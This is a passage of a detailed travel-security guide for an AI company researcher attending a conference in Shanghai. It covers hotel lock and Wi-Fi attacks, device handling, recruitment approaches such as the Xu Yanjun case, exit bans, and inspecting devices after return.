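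A larger flaw became public in March 2024. *Unsaflok* (Wouters, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described how a single pair of forged keycards could open every room in a hotel that uses Saflok locks. To forge the pair, an attacker has to read one card from the hotel, which can be an expired one, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29916* (2024), an official record of the flaw. The flaw affected more than three million locks at 13,000 properties in 131 countries. The article *Unsaflok* by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, puts that at roughly one in six hotel locks worldwide.

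The manufacturer, Dormakaba, learned of the flaw in September 2022 and began installing a fix in November 2023. By March 2024 it had updated or replaced 36 percent of the locks (The Hacker News, 2024), leaving about 1.9 million unfixed. That number must be much smaller by now, but after the Onity case it would be surprising if every hotel had paid for the work.

Dark Reading's *Millions of Hotel Rooms Worldwide Vulnerable to Door Lock Exploit* explains that guests can use a free phone app to check whether their keycard is a MIFARE Ultralight C, the newer type used by updated Saflok locks. The researcher doesn't need to do this in Shanghai, because she would have to install another app on her loaner phone, and a secure lock makes little difference if an official can ask the front desk for a key. Forged cards also open the deadbolt, but a door chain does help while she is asleep inside.

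The public case closest to hers is from late 2007, when Carlos Gutierrez, then the US commerce secretary, made an official trip to China. News outlets later reported a suspicion, never much more than that, that someone had copied the contents of his laptop there. The case is old, but several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so a shortage of recent public cases is not very reassuring.

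### Carrying the laptop or leaving it behind

The surest way to prevent an unattended-device attack is to carry the device everywhere. The researcher should always carry her phone. A modest laptop weighs a bit more than a kilogram, so she can reasonably carry that too for four days.

Carrying the laptop also has risks. She could leave the bag in a taxi, or a thief could snatch it, although encryption should protect the contents if she has switched the laptop off. If the laptop is already infected, spyware could also record her conversations wherever she takes it, including at meals. Switching it off removes most of that risk, since ordinary spyware can't record when the system isn't running.

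At some events, such as a formal dinner with a cloakroom, she can't keep the bag with her. Handing it to an attendant is no safer than leaving it in her room. If a colleague from her company is on the same trip, they can take turns looking after both laptops. Otherwise she should switch the laptop off before leaving it and not enter any passwords on it afterwards until she gets home, just as if a border officer had taken it into another room.

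This rule is strict, given that probably nobody has touched the laptop. In Lisbon she could ignore it, as most business travellers do. In Shanghai, one lapse would put only a few slides and a temporary mailbox at risk, but following the rule is easy because the organisers have her slides and she can read her mail on the phone. The rule matters far more for someone who has taken their usual work laptop to China against advice. Even a half-hour visit to the hotel gym is too long to leave that laptop unattended.

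### Hotel Wi-Fi after DarkHotel

A group that Kaspersky (2014) named Darkhotel ran the best-documented campaign against hotel guests. The group broke into the networks of luxury hotels, without entering guests' rooms, and waited for a chosen guest to log in to the Wi-Fi with a surname and room number. It then offered the guest a fake update for a familiar program, such as Adobe Flash or Google Toolbar. Accepting it installed a back door, which the group could use to add software that recorded the guest's typing and collected passwords saved in the browser. The group later deleted its tools from the hotel's network.

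The targets included chief executives and senior research staff. Kaspersky's *The Darkhotel APT* gives a total of thousands of victims since 2008, but that includes infections from malicious files the group spread indiscriminately over file-sharing networks, so the number of hotel victims is unclear. The hotel attacks were most frequent from August 2010 through 2013. When Kaspersky researchers took bait computers to the sites of earlier attacks, nobody attacked them, so the group probably picked its victims individually.

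Auchard (2014) reported for Reuters that investigators could not explain how the attackers seemed to know each victim's itinerary. The Chinese authorities would know where the researcher was staying, because hotels in China have to register foreign guests with the police.

The details of the DarkHotel attacks are out of date. Adobe and Google have withdrawn Flash and Google Toolbar, and most websites and mail services now encrypt all traffic between their servers and the user's device. The browser also checks that it has reached the real server. Someone who runs a hotel network therefore can't normally read a guest's mail, intercept her password or insert a malicious file into an ordinary web page. These were serious dangers in 2010, and much of the travel advice still in circulation dates from then.

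Encryption leaves several problems unsolved:

- The network's operator can still see which services a guest uses, when she uses them and how much data she sends.
- The operator controls the login page and can put anything on it, including a fake update.
- An attacker may be able to break into a device through a flaw in its wireless hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi chips that affected billions of phones and required no action from the owner. An updated phone no longer has that flaw, but it may have others.
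- Anyone can set up a fake network with the hotel's or the conference's name.

The fake update remains the most worrying of these, because encryption no longer keeps the attacker out once a guest installs the attacker's software. In July 2025, Microsoft reported that a Russian state group had been using a recent version of the trick against foreign embassies in Moscow, through local internet providers. The group sent diplomats' devices to a login page like those in hotels, then offered a download disguised as Kaspersky's antivirus program. The download added a certificate that made the device trust websites under the group's control. Because the group could work from the providers, it didn't have to break into any building's network. The Chinese state has at least as much influence over providers in Shanghai as the Russian state has over those in Moscow.

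The researcher should therefore install nothing in China, even if a page or pop-up prompts her to. Her IT team updated both devices the day before she left, and they can go four days without another update. If the browser shows a certificate warning, she should close the page.

### VPNs and mobile data in China

In 2014 the standard protection on hotel Wi-Fi was a VPN, which hides a traveller's traffic from the local network. AFP's *Hackers target CEOs in 'Darkhotel' scheme* (2014) lists it among its precautions. A VPN still helps in most countries, but it can't start until the guest has got past the login page, which may show a fake update.

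VPNs are less dependable in China. The government permits only services it has approved, and its filters detect and block many of the others, so a connection may work one day and fail the next. Foreign companies with Chinese offices can lease approved lines from the state telecom operators, but a visitor can't arrange one for a four-day trip. An employer that wants its travellers to use a VPN in China should ask its lawyers first. The researcher can't use her company's VPN because an administrator revoked her certificate before she left.

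She can avoid most of these problems by using mobile data. When a phone with a foreign SIM roams in China, its data usually travels to the foreign operator before reaching the open internet, so foreign services that are blocked on the hotel's Wi-Fi often work. She can share this connection with her laptop through her own cable, so she doesn't have to connect the laptop to the hotel's or the hall's Wi-Fi or open their login pages on it. The Chinese operator can see how much data she uses, but it can't read mail encrypted on its way to the server.

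Roaming data for four days of email and a few video calls costs little. If the connection fails, the traveller should wait or use the telephone. Joining the conference Wi-Fi even for a minute to send a file would make the other precautions pointless.

### Chargers, gifts and borrowed equipment

RAND found charging cables on sale for as little as $180 with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of the connected device. For $80, anyone could buy a USB stick that registers as a keyboard when plugged into a laptop and then types the attacker's commands. These prices explain why planted devices are the only method in the table above that the experts scored higher than 1 for amateurs.

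Travellers worry more than they should about public charging points. A current phone requires its owner's approval before it exchanges data over a cable, and the loaner's hardened mode restricts wired connections further. The researcher has her own charger, and a wall socket supplies only power. She needs to be more careful about cables other people offer to lend her.

Conference material deserves the same suspicion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount a case reported in 2015, in which people who had attended a scientific conference in Houston were posted CD-ROMs of the proceedings. A sophisticated hacking group had added malicious software to the discs. The recipients had good reason to trust discs from an event they had attended. Few laptops can read a CD-ROM now, but organisers still give away USB sticks and battery packs.

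Refusing a gift may offend the host and is unnecessary, because the researcher can accept it and then leave behind anything with a battery, a plug or a port. A book or a box of tea is probably harmless. Even a wooden ornament has once hidden a listening device, though. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved Great Seal of the United States containing a bug that had no power supply of its own, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952. Such a device would be much less useful on a researcher's bookshelf than in an embassy, and she can keep the gift out of her office.

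### Screens and microphones

In a 2016 trial sponsored by 3M, which sells privacy filters for screens, testers read sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts. The trial took place in offices, so the exact figure may not apply to a conference. But the basic finding is easy to believe, since anyone in the row behind can read a laptop screen, and a phone camera can record it from further away.

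A privacy filter darkens the screen for anyone looking at it from the side. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include filters only at their fourth security level, which seems late for something so cheap. Filters are useful on planes and in cafés, but they don't block the view from directly behind, so travelers should also sit with their backs to a wall.

The researcher's paper notebook might contain secrets even if her loaner's screen shows none. Suppose she listens to a talk about training data and realises that the speaker's method would fix a weakness in her employer's recipe. She will naturally want to write this down, but one line could reveal both the weakness and the approach behind it. She should write down only what the speaker said and wait to record her own idea until the flight home, or preferably until she is back at her desk.

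Microphones are harder to avoid than cameras. In 2018 security researchers found that attackers could listen through Crestron touch panels, which were then common in hotels and conference rooms. In late 2025 a flaw in a Google protocol for Bluetooth accessories let strangers connect to some headphones and listen through them. Wired earphones avoid that problem. Eavesdroppers can also listen from outside. One directional microphone on the market has an advertised range of 150 metres, and in 2014 MIT researchers recovered speech from video of a crisp packet that vibrated as someone talked nearby.

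Visitors can't search a hotel room well enough to rule all this out, and officials may question anyone they find unscrewing a smoke alarm. It is easier to say nothing private there. When the researcher calls her manager from the room, encryption may protect the call on its way to California, but a microphone by the bed picks up her half of it. She can discuss flights and the weather. If her manager starts to ask about work, she should say that it can wait, and her manager should know before the trip to expect this.

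She should also assume that a camera may be pointing at the desk. When she types her passphrase, she can hide her hands behind the half-closed lid or under a jacket. This takes a few seconds and defeats the method RAND describes for unlocking a copied drive.

### On the day of the talk

On the second morning the researcher revises her slides at breakfast, using only material her reviewer approved. She emails the PDF to the organisers through her phone so she doesn't have to plug a USB stick into their computer and then into her own laptop.

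She presents from the conference hall's lectern computer. Many halls also offer speakers a single USB-C cable that connects their own laptop to the projector, microphone and network. This is convenient, but she avoids it because the cable carries data as well as pictures. If the lectern computer fails, she can use her own laptop with the HDMI adapter she brought, which needs to carry only picture and sound.

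The organisers will probably offer her a remote control to change slides. Its receiver plugs into a USB port and acts as a keyboard, like the $80 attack stick. Using it with the organisers' computer is harmless to her, but she shouldn't plug it into her own. There, she can change slides with the arrow key.

During the talk, she keeps her bag by the lectern, where she can see it. She is most likely to lose sight of it just afterwards, when people come up with questions and someone suggests continuing over coffee.

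## Handling approaches, questioning and exit bans

Someone who invites a researcher for coffee after her talk most likely just enjoyed the talk. But intelligence officers and academics who do favours for them can also attend conferences, and she won't be able to identify them by their manners or business cards.

Strangers can approach a staff member in San Francisco, but in Shanghai the host state controls the setting. Its officers can arrange who meets her at the airport, who sits beside her at dinner and how long she stays away from her room. A university can pay her to visit, which may make her feel she owes something in return. If friendly approaches fail, officials can question her or stop her from leaving the country.

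Device security doesn't protect what a traveller knows, so she could still explain a training recipe in a short, casual conversation. Whether she does depends on her judgement and on what she and her employer agreed before she left.

### How Xu Yanjun recruited engineers

The fullest public account of such an approach comes from the prosecution of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who collected foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes how he worked between 2013 and 2018. Xu and his colleagues invited experts from foreign companies to give talks in China, covered their travel and paid them extra. Before each visit, Xu met Chinese aviation experts to tell them which technology he wanted. These experts then met the visitor and afterwards judged what the information was worth and whether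 to ask for more. Xu used the name Qu Hui and said he was from a provincial science association. He generally chose people with connections to China.

In March 2017 a man named Chen Feng used LinkedIn to contact David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio. Chen said he ran international exchanges at an aeronautics university in Nanjing. Zheng specialised in composite jet-engine fan blades, which no other company had managed to copy. He agreed to speak during a visit to his family and warned Chen that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information, but didn't tell GE about the invitation.

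On 10 May, according to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018), Chen asked Zheng to focus on how GE designed and manufactured with its signature material. Before he left, Zheng copied five export-controlled GE training files to his personal computer. He gave the talk on 2 June, had meals with "Qu Hui" before and after it, and accepted $3,500. He then seems to have had second thoughts. FBI agent Hull's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) says Zheng asked the university to delete his slides and sent a version with less in it. Xu invited him back for the following year.

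The FBI interviewed Zheng that November. He confessed after nearly eight hours and agreed to cooperate, as Hull recalled in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026). From then on the FBI scripted Zheng's messages, but Xu's requests were real. In February 2018 Xu asked for a listing of the files on Zheng's work laptop and told him how to sort it. Zheng sent a heavily edited listing that GE had approved. Xu then asked him to bring the laptop to Europe, where Zheng claimed to have a business trip. According to Hull, the plan was to collect the laptop in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris.

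Belgian police arrested Xu in Brussels on 1 April 2018, and a US judge later sentenced him to 20 years. He served much less because President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner swap (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*).

An officer can use even a harmless-looking list of file names to work out what to ask for next. An AI researcher might give away similar information by answering a casual question about what her team's projects are called or who works on them.

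The case of Arthur Gau, a Honeywell engineer whom Xu also targeted, shows how slowly an obligation can build. Protothema's *A Chinese spy wanted GE's secrets but the US got China's instead* (2022), an extract from Bloomberg Businessweek, describes how a university contact paid Gau's airfare on earlier trips and, in 2003, paid for a Yangtze cruise for him and his mother. Gau ignored a later offer of money for information, and the invitations stopped. The contact wrote again in 2014. In 2016 Xu pressed $3,000 in cash on Gau, who tried to hand it back but then kept it. In 2017 Gau emailed slides with sensitive design data and gave a private lecture in a hotel room. He told a judge, "Because of the payment, I felt obligated."

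According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu also worked with other officers to copy or hack computers in hotel rooms while their owners were at the dinners with people from the ministry.

Xu may have been unusually careless. He backed up a work diary to iCloud, and more careful officers are less likely to appear in court records. Hull knows of no other Chinese intelligence officer whom the US has extradited and tried, so nobody can tell from this case how often the method succeeds.

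### Where a travel rule could have stopped it

| Date | What happened | A rule that could have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Chen invites Zheng, who doesn't tell GE | Staff report every invitation to speak abroad, even during a family visit |
| 10 May | Chen asks about GE's own material | The employer lists closed subjects and reviews the slides |
| Before departure | Zheng copies five files to his own computer | Security software flags the download |
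| Early June | Zheng has meals with "Qu Hui" and takes $3,500 | Staff accept no money from hosts and report new contacts |
| After the trip | Xu invites him back | Someone at the company asks how the trip went |
| February–March 2018, with the FBI in control | Xu asks for the file listing and the laptop | The company keeps work laptops away from anyone who has asked about their contents, in any country |

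GE already had confidentiality agreements, regular training and need-to-know limits on its files, but it didn't know about the trip and so could not act on it. A rule would have had the best chance of working in March (first row), because Zheng had done nothing wrong by then and had little reason to hide the invitation. By late May he had copied the files, and a rule that relied on his honesty would probably have failed.

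A country list would have missed the last step completely. Few employers would put the Netherlands or Belgium on one.

GE told the FBI that the work behind the information on the laptop had cost about $1.42 billion. The sentencing judge, who wanted a cautious figure, arrived at about $50 million by assuming that a Chinese competitor would take one percent of GE's commercial engine business for a single year. GE's figure is the cost of producing the knowledge, which can be far more than a rival gains from it.

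Zheng avoided prosecution on condition that he never work in aviation again. An engineer who hears only that part of the story may keep quiet about a mistake, so employers should promise that staff who report an approach promptly won't lose their jobs over it.

### What to settle before the trip

The researcher has already done better than Zheng by forwarding her invitation. Her security team now checks the host by calling the organisers on a number it found independently, since a business card can be faked, and by asking one or two of the other speakers whether they are going. It also finds out who pays for the event. State money is common at Chinese conferences and isn't a reason to refuse. A request to speak about something closer to her employer's unpublished work would be more worrying, as would an extra private session for a few engineers.

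Her employer pays for her flights and hotel, and she takes no speaking fee. If the organisers insist on paying for every speaker's room, the company can reimburse them.

She and her manager then agree in writing which subjects are off limits. These include the recipe, the size of the training cluster, the unreleased model, her colleagues' roles and the company's security. The detailed list would be very useful to a spy, so she leaves it in California. She travels with a version short enough to remember: she may discuss the paper, the approved slides and anything else her company has published.

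She also has to refuse consistently, giving the same reply to every guess. If someone suggests four explanations for her employer's low training costs, and she laughs at three but says she can't discuss the fourth, she reveals that the fourth is correct.

### Declining, leaving and calling home

The traveller only needs to say, "I can only talk about what's in the paper." Most researchers will accept this because many of them have similar rules. She can then ask about the other person's work. If they return to the subject she declined to discuss, she says good night and leaves. She doesn't need an excuse, and if she invents one, such as an appointment, the other person can offer to help by getting her a taxi.

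Some requests should end a meeting at once:

- an offer of cash, or of paid consulting on her employer's field
- a suggestion that she not mention the meeting to her employer (Xu proposed a coffee shop so that Zheng's colleagues wouldn't see them)
- a move from a public place to a private room
- a request for a document, a list of files or a colleague's contact details

She should also turn down unpublished material from Chinese researchers. China's espionage and state secrets laws are broad, and accepting it could get both her and the researcher into trouble.

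If someone leaves an envelope of money on the table, the traveller leaves it there. If she finds it in her bag later, she tells the company that day and hands it over when she gets home. Gau's case suggests that taking money matters mainly because it makes the next request harder to refuse.

She calls the security team the same evening and assumes that others may be listening. She can say "I'd like to come home early", which is enough for the team to change her flight without asking why. A code phrase would be a mistake, because she might have to explain it to an official who already suspects her of spying.

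### If officials question her

A traveller can walk away from a persistent stranger but not from the police. If officials want to interview her, she first asks the same questions she would ask at the border, and also whether she is free to leave. She then asks to contact her consulate, and repeats the request each time a new official takes over.

If she is a US citizen, the US-China consular convention requires the Chinese authorities to notify the consulate within four days of detaining her and to allow visits. Consular officers can give her a list of lawyers and contact her family, but they can't act as her lawyer or order her release. The duty to notify may not apply to an exit ban without detention, so in that case she should call the consulate herself.

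The employee answers questions about her identity and her trip truthfully. Chinese criminal procedure requires suspects to answer relevant questions, so she can't rely on a right to silence. When officials ask about her employer's technology, she says that her contract forbids her to discuss it and that US export law may too. She doesn't guess or make up a technical answer to satisfy them.

Chinese investigators normally write up an interview and ask the person to sign the record. She should not sign:

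- anything in a language she can't read, until an interpreter she trusts or a consular officer has gone through it
- a confession, or a description of her employer's technology
- a promise to help in future or to keep the conversation secret

If they insist, she can write in English beside her signature that she couldn't read the document. The note may not help her in a Chinese court, but it leaves a record for the consulate and her lawyer.

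An official may offer to resolve a traveller's problem in exchange for a small favour later. She should say no if she safely can. If she says yes because she is frightened, she should tell her employer as soon as she is home, since an officer can use a secret promise against her for years.

### Exit bans

An exit ban stops someone from leaving the country without detaining them. Chinese law allows the authorities to impose one on a foreigner who is a suspect in a criminal case, or on one involved in an unresolved civil case if a court decides to. According to the rights group Safeguard Defenders, cited in Hong Kong Free Press' *China steps up use of exit bans under Xi Jinping* (2023), at least 15 laws provided for exit bans by 2023, five of them new or amended since 2018.

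Exit bans in civil cases are easy to overlook. *New rules give China more excuses to enforce exit bans on foreigners* describes the case of Richard O'Halloran, an Irish businessman who couldn't leave China for nearly three years because of a commercial dispute. Before a trip, an employer should therefore check whether it is in a dispute with any Chinese company.

One of two exit-ban cases that became public in July 2025 involved Chenyue Mao, a Wells Fargo banker based in Atlanta, who had entered China a few weeks earlier and found that she couldn't leave. China's foreign ministry said she was implicated in a criminal case (Caixin, *Wells Fargo Executive Barred From Leaving China Amid Criminal Probe*, 2025) but gave few details. She returned to the United States in September after the two governments negotiated, according to Malay Mail (2025).

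The other was a US Patent and Trademark Office employee who had gone to see family. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) noted that Chinese authorities had reportedly kept him from leaving since April because he hadn't disclosed his government job on his visa application. Both travellers were born in China and held US citizenship, which did not prevent the bans. Carrying loaner phones would not have prevented them either.

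The total number of Chinese exit bans is uncertain. *China Monitor #1*, from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), uses Chinese court data to estimate that bans affected at least 53,000 Chinese and foreign nationals in 2024. Safeguard Defenders estimates that at least tens of thousands of people are under a ban at any one time, not counting the millions restricted because of their ethnicity. The Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group, estimated that more than 30 Americans were under bans in September 2024.

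A four-day visitor with no dispute, no criminal case and an accurate visa form is unlikely to face an exit ban. But many people learn of a ban only at the airport, often without being told why. If this happens to the researcher, she asks for the decision in writing and the name of the authority behind it, then calls the consulate and her employer. She shouldn't try to cross the border elsewhere, because an illegal exit would give officials a real offence to charge her with.

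### China's border rules of September 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, added to these powers with rules that took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Zhou points out that the article sets no time limit on this ban. For citizens whose illegal acts abroad endanger national security and interests, the ban lasts six months to three years from their return to China.

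The authority must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal. It can withhold the notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could easily apply to an AI researcher.

These new bans do not cover foreigners. The regulation specifies Chinese citizens, although the Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) refers to "individuals". Under the rules, foreigners who make false statements in a visa application or at the border face a ban on entering China for one to five years. Immigration officers may also ask any traveller for electronic data when checking their identity or reasons for a trip.

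Foreigners can still face exit bans under the older laws. Two decrees from April 2026 also allow bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against China, as The Jerusalem Post reported. A US developer that turns away Chinese customers because of US restrictions might conceivably count as such a company, so its lawyers should review the decrees before anyone travels.

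### Chinese staff who visit their families

For a Chinese citizen at a US AI developer, the main worry is how broadly officials will read Article 4. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that it requires an actual violation and that nobody may be stopped merely for their occupation or employer. On that reading, the technology clause poses little risk to a colleague who studied in California and has only worked there, but more to someone who left a Chinese AI company for a US rival. Song and Guan tell companies to pay particular attention to AI research staff and to moves to overseas competitors, and warn that even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology.

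Others are less reassured, including Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, who said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. The clause on conduct abroad seems the more worrying one for people who live overseas, because Chinese embassies can help verify what they did there, a power noted by the human rights group HRIC (2026). China's internet regulator says the rules target illegal activity and won't affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

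By 6 November, the Japanese firm Timewell (2026) had found no implementing rules for the technology ban and no reported use of it. But China already applies an approval system to its own AI staff, which suggests that officials take the subject seriously.

Article 4 stops applying to someone who changes nationality, but the change can create new problems. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality automatically loses her Chinese one. If a former Chinese citizen who is now American enters on her old Chinese documents, officials may treat her as Chinese and refuse her access to the US consulate. She should settle her records before the trip and travel on her US passport.

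An employer should offer affected staff a confidential hour with an independent Chinese lawyer before they book travel. The lawyer can ask about earlier jobs in China, old confidentiality agreements and any technology they took out of the country. Someone with a worrying history could meet their parents in Singapore or Bangkok instead, and the company could pay for the parents' flights. That would cost a few thousand dollars and be kinder than banning family visits.

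If employers responded to Xu's preference for people with connections to China by watching those staff more closely than others, they would be unfair to the people he was trying to exploit and would probably make them less willing to report an approach. The reporting rule for these staff should depend on what they know, as it does for everyone else, and the legal advice should be voluntary.

### What the employer owes a detained employee

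Wells Fargo suspended all travel to China after learning that Mao couldn't leave, and said it was working through "the appropriate channels" to bring her home, according to The Standard's *Wells Fargo suspends China travel after employee exit ban, source says* (2025). Stopping other trips is a sensible first step, but it doesn't help the person already there.

Before sending someone to a high-risk country, an employer should promise in writing to keep paying her salary and hold her job open for as long as she is unable to leave, which might be years. It should also promise to pay for her housing and for a Chinese lawyer who represents only her. The company's own lawyer has a conflict of interest, because the company may want her to stay silent about its technology when talking would help her get home.

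Her family gets one named contact who calls regularly, even when there is no news. The company covers urgent costs such as childcare, and it checks whether her family's right to live in the United States depends on her employment. Publicity can help some detainees and harm others, so the company shouldn't speak to reporters without the family's agreement and advice from the consulate.

The company should also tell her before she leaves that her safety comes before its secrets. If the earlier estimate is right, rivals would match the recipe's advantage in about 16 months, less than half the time O'Halloran was stuck in China. No employer should expect her to lose years of her life to protect that advantage. A company that can't accept the risk of losing the recipe should not send her.

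## Checking devices, accounts and people after return

When the researcher lands in San Francisco, her loaner laptop and phone still hold almost nothing worth stealing, but someone in Shanghai may have tampered with them. Tampering could do far more harm than data theft if she connects the laptop to the office Wi-Fi or plugs the phone into her usual computer.

### Handing in the devices and changing passwords

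She switches both devices off before landing and leaves them off, even at home, because her usual work laptop is on the Wi-Fi there. Oklahoma State University tells travellers to keep such devices off home and work networks, and warns that standard antivirus software may miss a compromise. If she lands on a Friday, the devices stay in a bag until Monday. A Faraday bag is best, because some spyware makes a phone look switched off when it is still on.

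A tired traveller may forget to keep a loaner off the company's network, so the network should reject loaners automatically. UMass Chan's *Safe computing while traveling internationally* includes an internal note, presumably published by mistake, suggesting that IT staff block the loaners by network address. Many devices now change their address to prevent tracking, so it is more reliable to admit only computers that have a company certificate and never issue certificates to loaners.

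On Monday she hands in both devices, the security key, the chargers and the cables. An administrator disables the temporary account at once but keeps its mailbox and login records. She then uses her usual laptop, which stayed at home, to change every other password she typed on the trip. The University of Rochester tells travelers to use a trusted computer that didn't travel, because spyware that captured the old password on a loaner could capture the new one too.

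William & Mary says travellers to high-risk countries are highly likely to have their university passwords captured. It gives no figures, and the estimate seems too pessimistic for someone whose logins are encrypted. But the researcher has only a few passwords to change, such as those for her airline and messaging accounts, so she changes them and signs out of all other sessions.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2010, last updated 2024) advises retiring any login token that left the traveller's possession. The researcher's key worked only with the account the administrator has just disabled, so the company can throw away the key and the cables.

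### Wiping, inspecting or destroying the hardware

| Choice | What it removes | What can remain | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the drive and reinstall the system | Files and ordinary spyware | Altered firmware and added hardware | Devices that stayed with the traveller |
| Rewrite the main firmware as well | Also malicious code in the start-up firmware | Altered firmware in other parts, and added hardware | The same devices, if the team has the tools |
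| Forensic inspection | Nothing | Everything, though the team may find some of it | Incidents where a finding would change what the company does |
| Destruction | Any threat from the device itself | Copies and passwords the attacker already has | Devices that officials or thieves have held |

Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove altered firmware, because the firmware is stored on its own chip, separate from the drive. The Intercept's *It's Impossible to Prove Your Laptop Hasn't Been Hacked* (2018) describes firmware malware sold by the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, which infected Windows again each time the owner reinstalled it. A reinstall also leaves in place any keystroke recorder added to the hardware, and an attacker could have moved the laptop's case, scratches included, onto a different machine of the same model.

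NIST's control for high-risk travel, whose text appears on myctrl.tools, gives the examples of examining a returned device for physical tampering, then purging the drive and reinstalling the system. These steps are enough for most trips, but they could leave altered firmware in place.

The University of Nebraska's *International Travel Guidance and Best Practices* sets a stricter rule for China. If a laptop leaves its owner's custody, even at customs, the university destroys it on return and never connects it to a university network. Nebraska forbids encryption on laptops going to China, so anyone holding one could read the drive or alter the system without a password, which makes destruction easier to justify. Staff should therefore take only equipment they are prepared to lose. After other trips, the IT team wipes the laptop and prepares it for the next user.

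The Australian Cyber Security Centre is more reluctant to discard equipment because of the cost. It would wipe a device with suspect firmware and reuse it where it poses no risk to sensitive data or likely targets. This may work for a large government department, but an AI developer's office has few such places, since even a laptop at reception has a microphone. Nebraska's rule suits a developer better because a modest loaner is cheap to replace.

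A company that wants to inspect a device has to do so before wiping it, because wiping erases most of the evidence. If the company destroys the device, it should destroy the motherboard too, because shredding only the drive leaves the firmware chips intact.

### What an inspection can find

Micah Lee, a security specialist at The Intercept, spent two years trying to catch someone tampering with a $700 laptop. On eight trips, three to Europe and five within the United States, he packed it in his checked luggage and left it on the desk in his hotel rooms. He compared the drive's contents and the main firmware before and after each trip, which took a few hours each time, and never found any tampering.

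Lee could have detected a single changed bit on the drive, but only because the laptop stayed off for the whole trip. The researcher used hers, and a working computer constantly writes logs and temporary files, so her security team can compare only the system files that it recorded before departure and that should not have changed since. Even Lee's firmware copies differed each time, because starting the laptop to make a copy changed some saved settings, so he had to take the copies apart and compare their components.

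Phones usually yield less evidence than laptops, and Android's ordinary logs are soon overwritten. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) describes a better log, which Amnesty helped Google design. It records successful unlocks, commands and file transfers over a debugging connection, app installations and removals, and the servers each app contacted. The phone encrypts the log with the owner's key and normally uploads it to the owner's Google account once a day. After a seizure, the team could check whether anyone had unlocked the phone, or installed an app and then removed it.

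The owner has to turn logging on before the trip. In May 2026 it worked only on Google's Pixel phones running Android 16 or later, which is a good reason to lend travellers Pixels. The log can include browsing history, so the company should get the traveller's agreement before she leaves.

A phone searched by police in China may no longer contain the app they used. Lookout (2025), a mobile security company, analysed Massistant, an Android app that Chinese police install on phones to collect messages, photos, contacts and location data. It is supposed to remove itself when an officer unplugs the phone, but owners have sometimes found it still there, presumably because the removal failed. Lookout's samples date from 2019 to early 2023, so the current version may remove itself more reliably. Lookout also mentions that researchers found lasting surveillance software on some phones that police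 had returned, but doesn't say how many.

In Russia, officers beat the programmer Kirill Parubets to get his phone's password and returned the phone after his 15 days in detention. He then noticed a strange notification, which led to an app he hadn't installed. *Something to Remember Us By* (2024), a report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, found that the app was a doctored call recorder that could track his location, record calls and read encrypted chats. Citizen Lab warns that other spyware may give no sign like the notification Parubets saw.

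Evidence of data extraction can last for years on an iPhone. In late 2025 Citizen Lab examined the phone of the Russian activist Andrey Pivovarov and found a record of a June 2021 USB connection to a Cellebrite extraction tool. A Russian police document confirmed the extraction, according to Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite*.

But an update can erase evidence. Frielingsdorf (2026) explains in *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log* that the first versions of iOS 26 overwrote a log that investigators had used to find older spyware. Apple fixed this in version 26.2, though newer spyware no longer leaves those traces. Frielingsdorf's company sells a rival detection method, but the overwritten log is still a good reason for the researcher not to update the phone before handing it in.

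Inspectors can also misread what they find. Pivovarov's MacBook showed failed logins from June 2021 and then a successful one with the same date, which made it look as if the police had guessed his password. Citizen Lab concluded that the successful login happened in 2024, after he got the laptop back. The battery had run flat, so the computer had restored the last date saved on its drive.

### The debriefing and the following weeks

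Someone from the security team, not her manager, spends about 20 minutes with the researcher while she still remembers the details. She brings her paper notebook. The NSF SECURE Center's *Travel Resource Guide* (2026), written for US universities, lists events that travellers should report, and most of them make good questions:

- Did anyone take your devices, or did you lose sight of them?
- Did anyone invite you to a closed meeting where you couldn't bring a phone?
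- Did anyone ask about unpublished work, or about your colleagues?
- Did anyone ask you to carry a package?
- Has anyone you don't know tried to connect with you on LinkedIn?

The interviewer should also ask the returning employee whether she said anything she now regrets. She is more likely to answer honestly if she trusts the company not to punish her for reporting it promptly. The guide's signs of a tapped phone, such as clicking on calls and a battery that drains quickly, are much less useful, because poor reception can cause both.

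The security team then watches her accounts. The Australian centre advises paying particular attention to failed logins on accounts whose passwords were recently changed, which suggest that someone is trying an old password. The Government of South Australia's *SACSF guideline cyber security when travelling overseas* also recommends watching for successful logins from overseas. Any attempt to log in to the researcher's disabled account would be suspicious, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

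New contacts are harder to judge. Many people who write after a conference just want a copy of the slides. The researcher should forward a message to the security team if it includes an unexpected file, offers paid work or returns to a subject she declined to discuss. Mail sent to her temporary address by someone she never gave it to could mean that somebody copied her mailbox, or only that the organisers shared a list of speakers.

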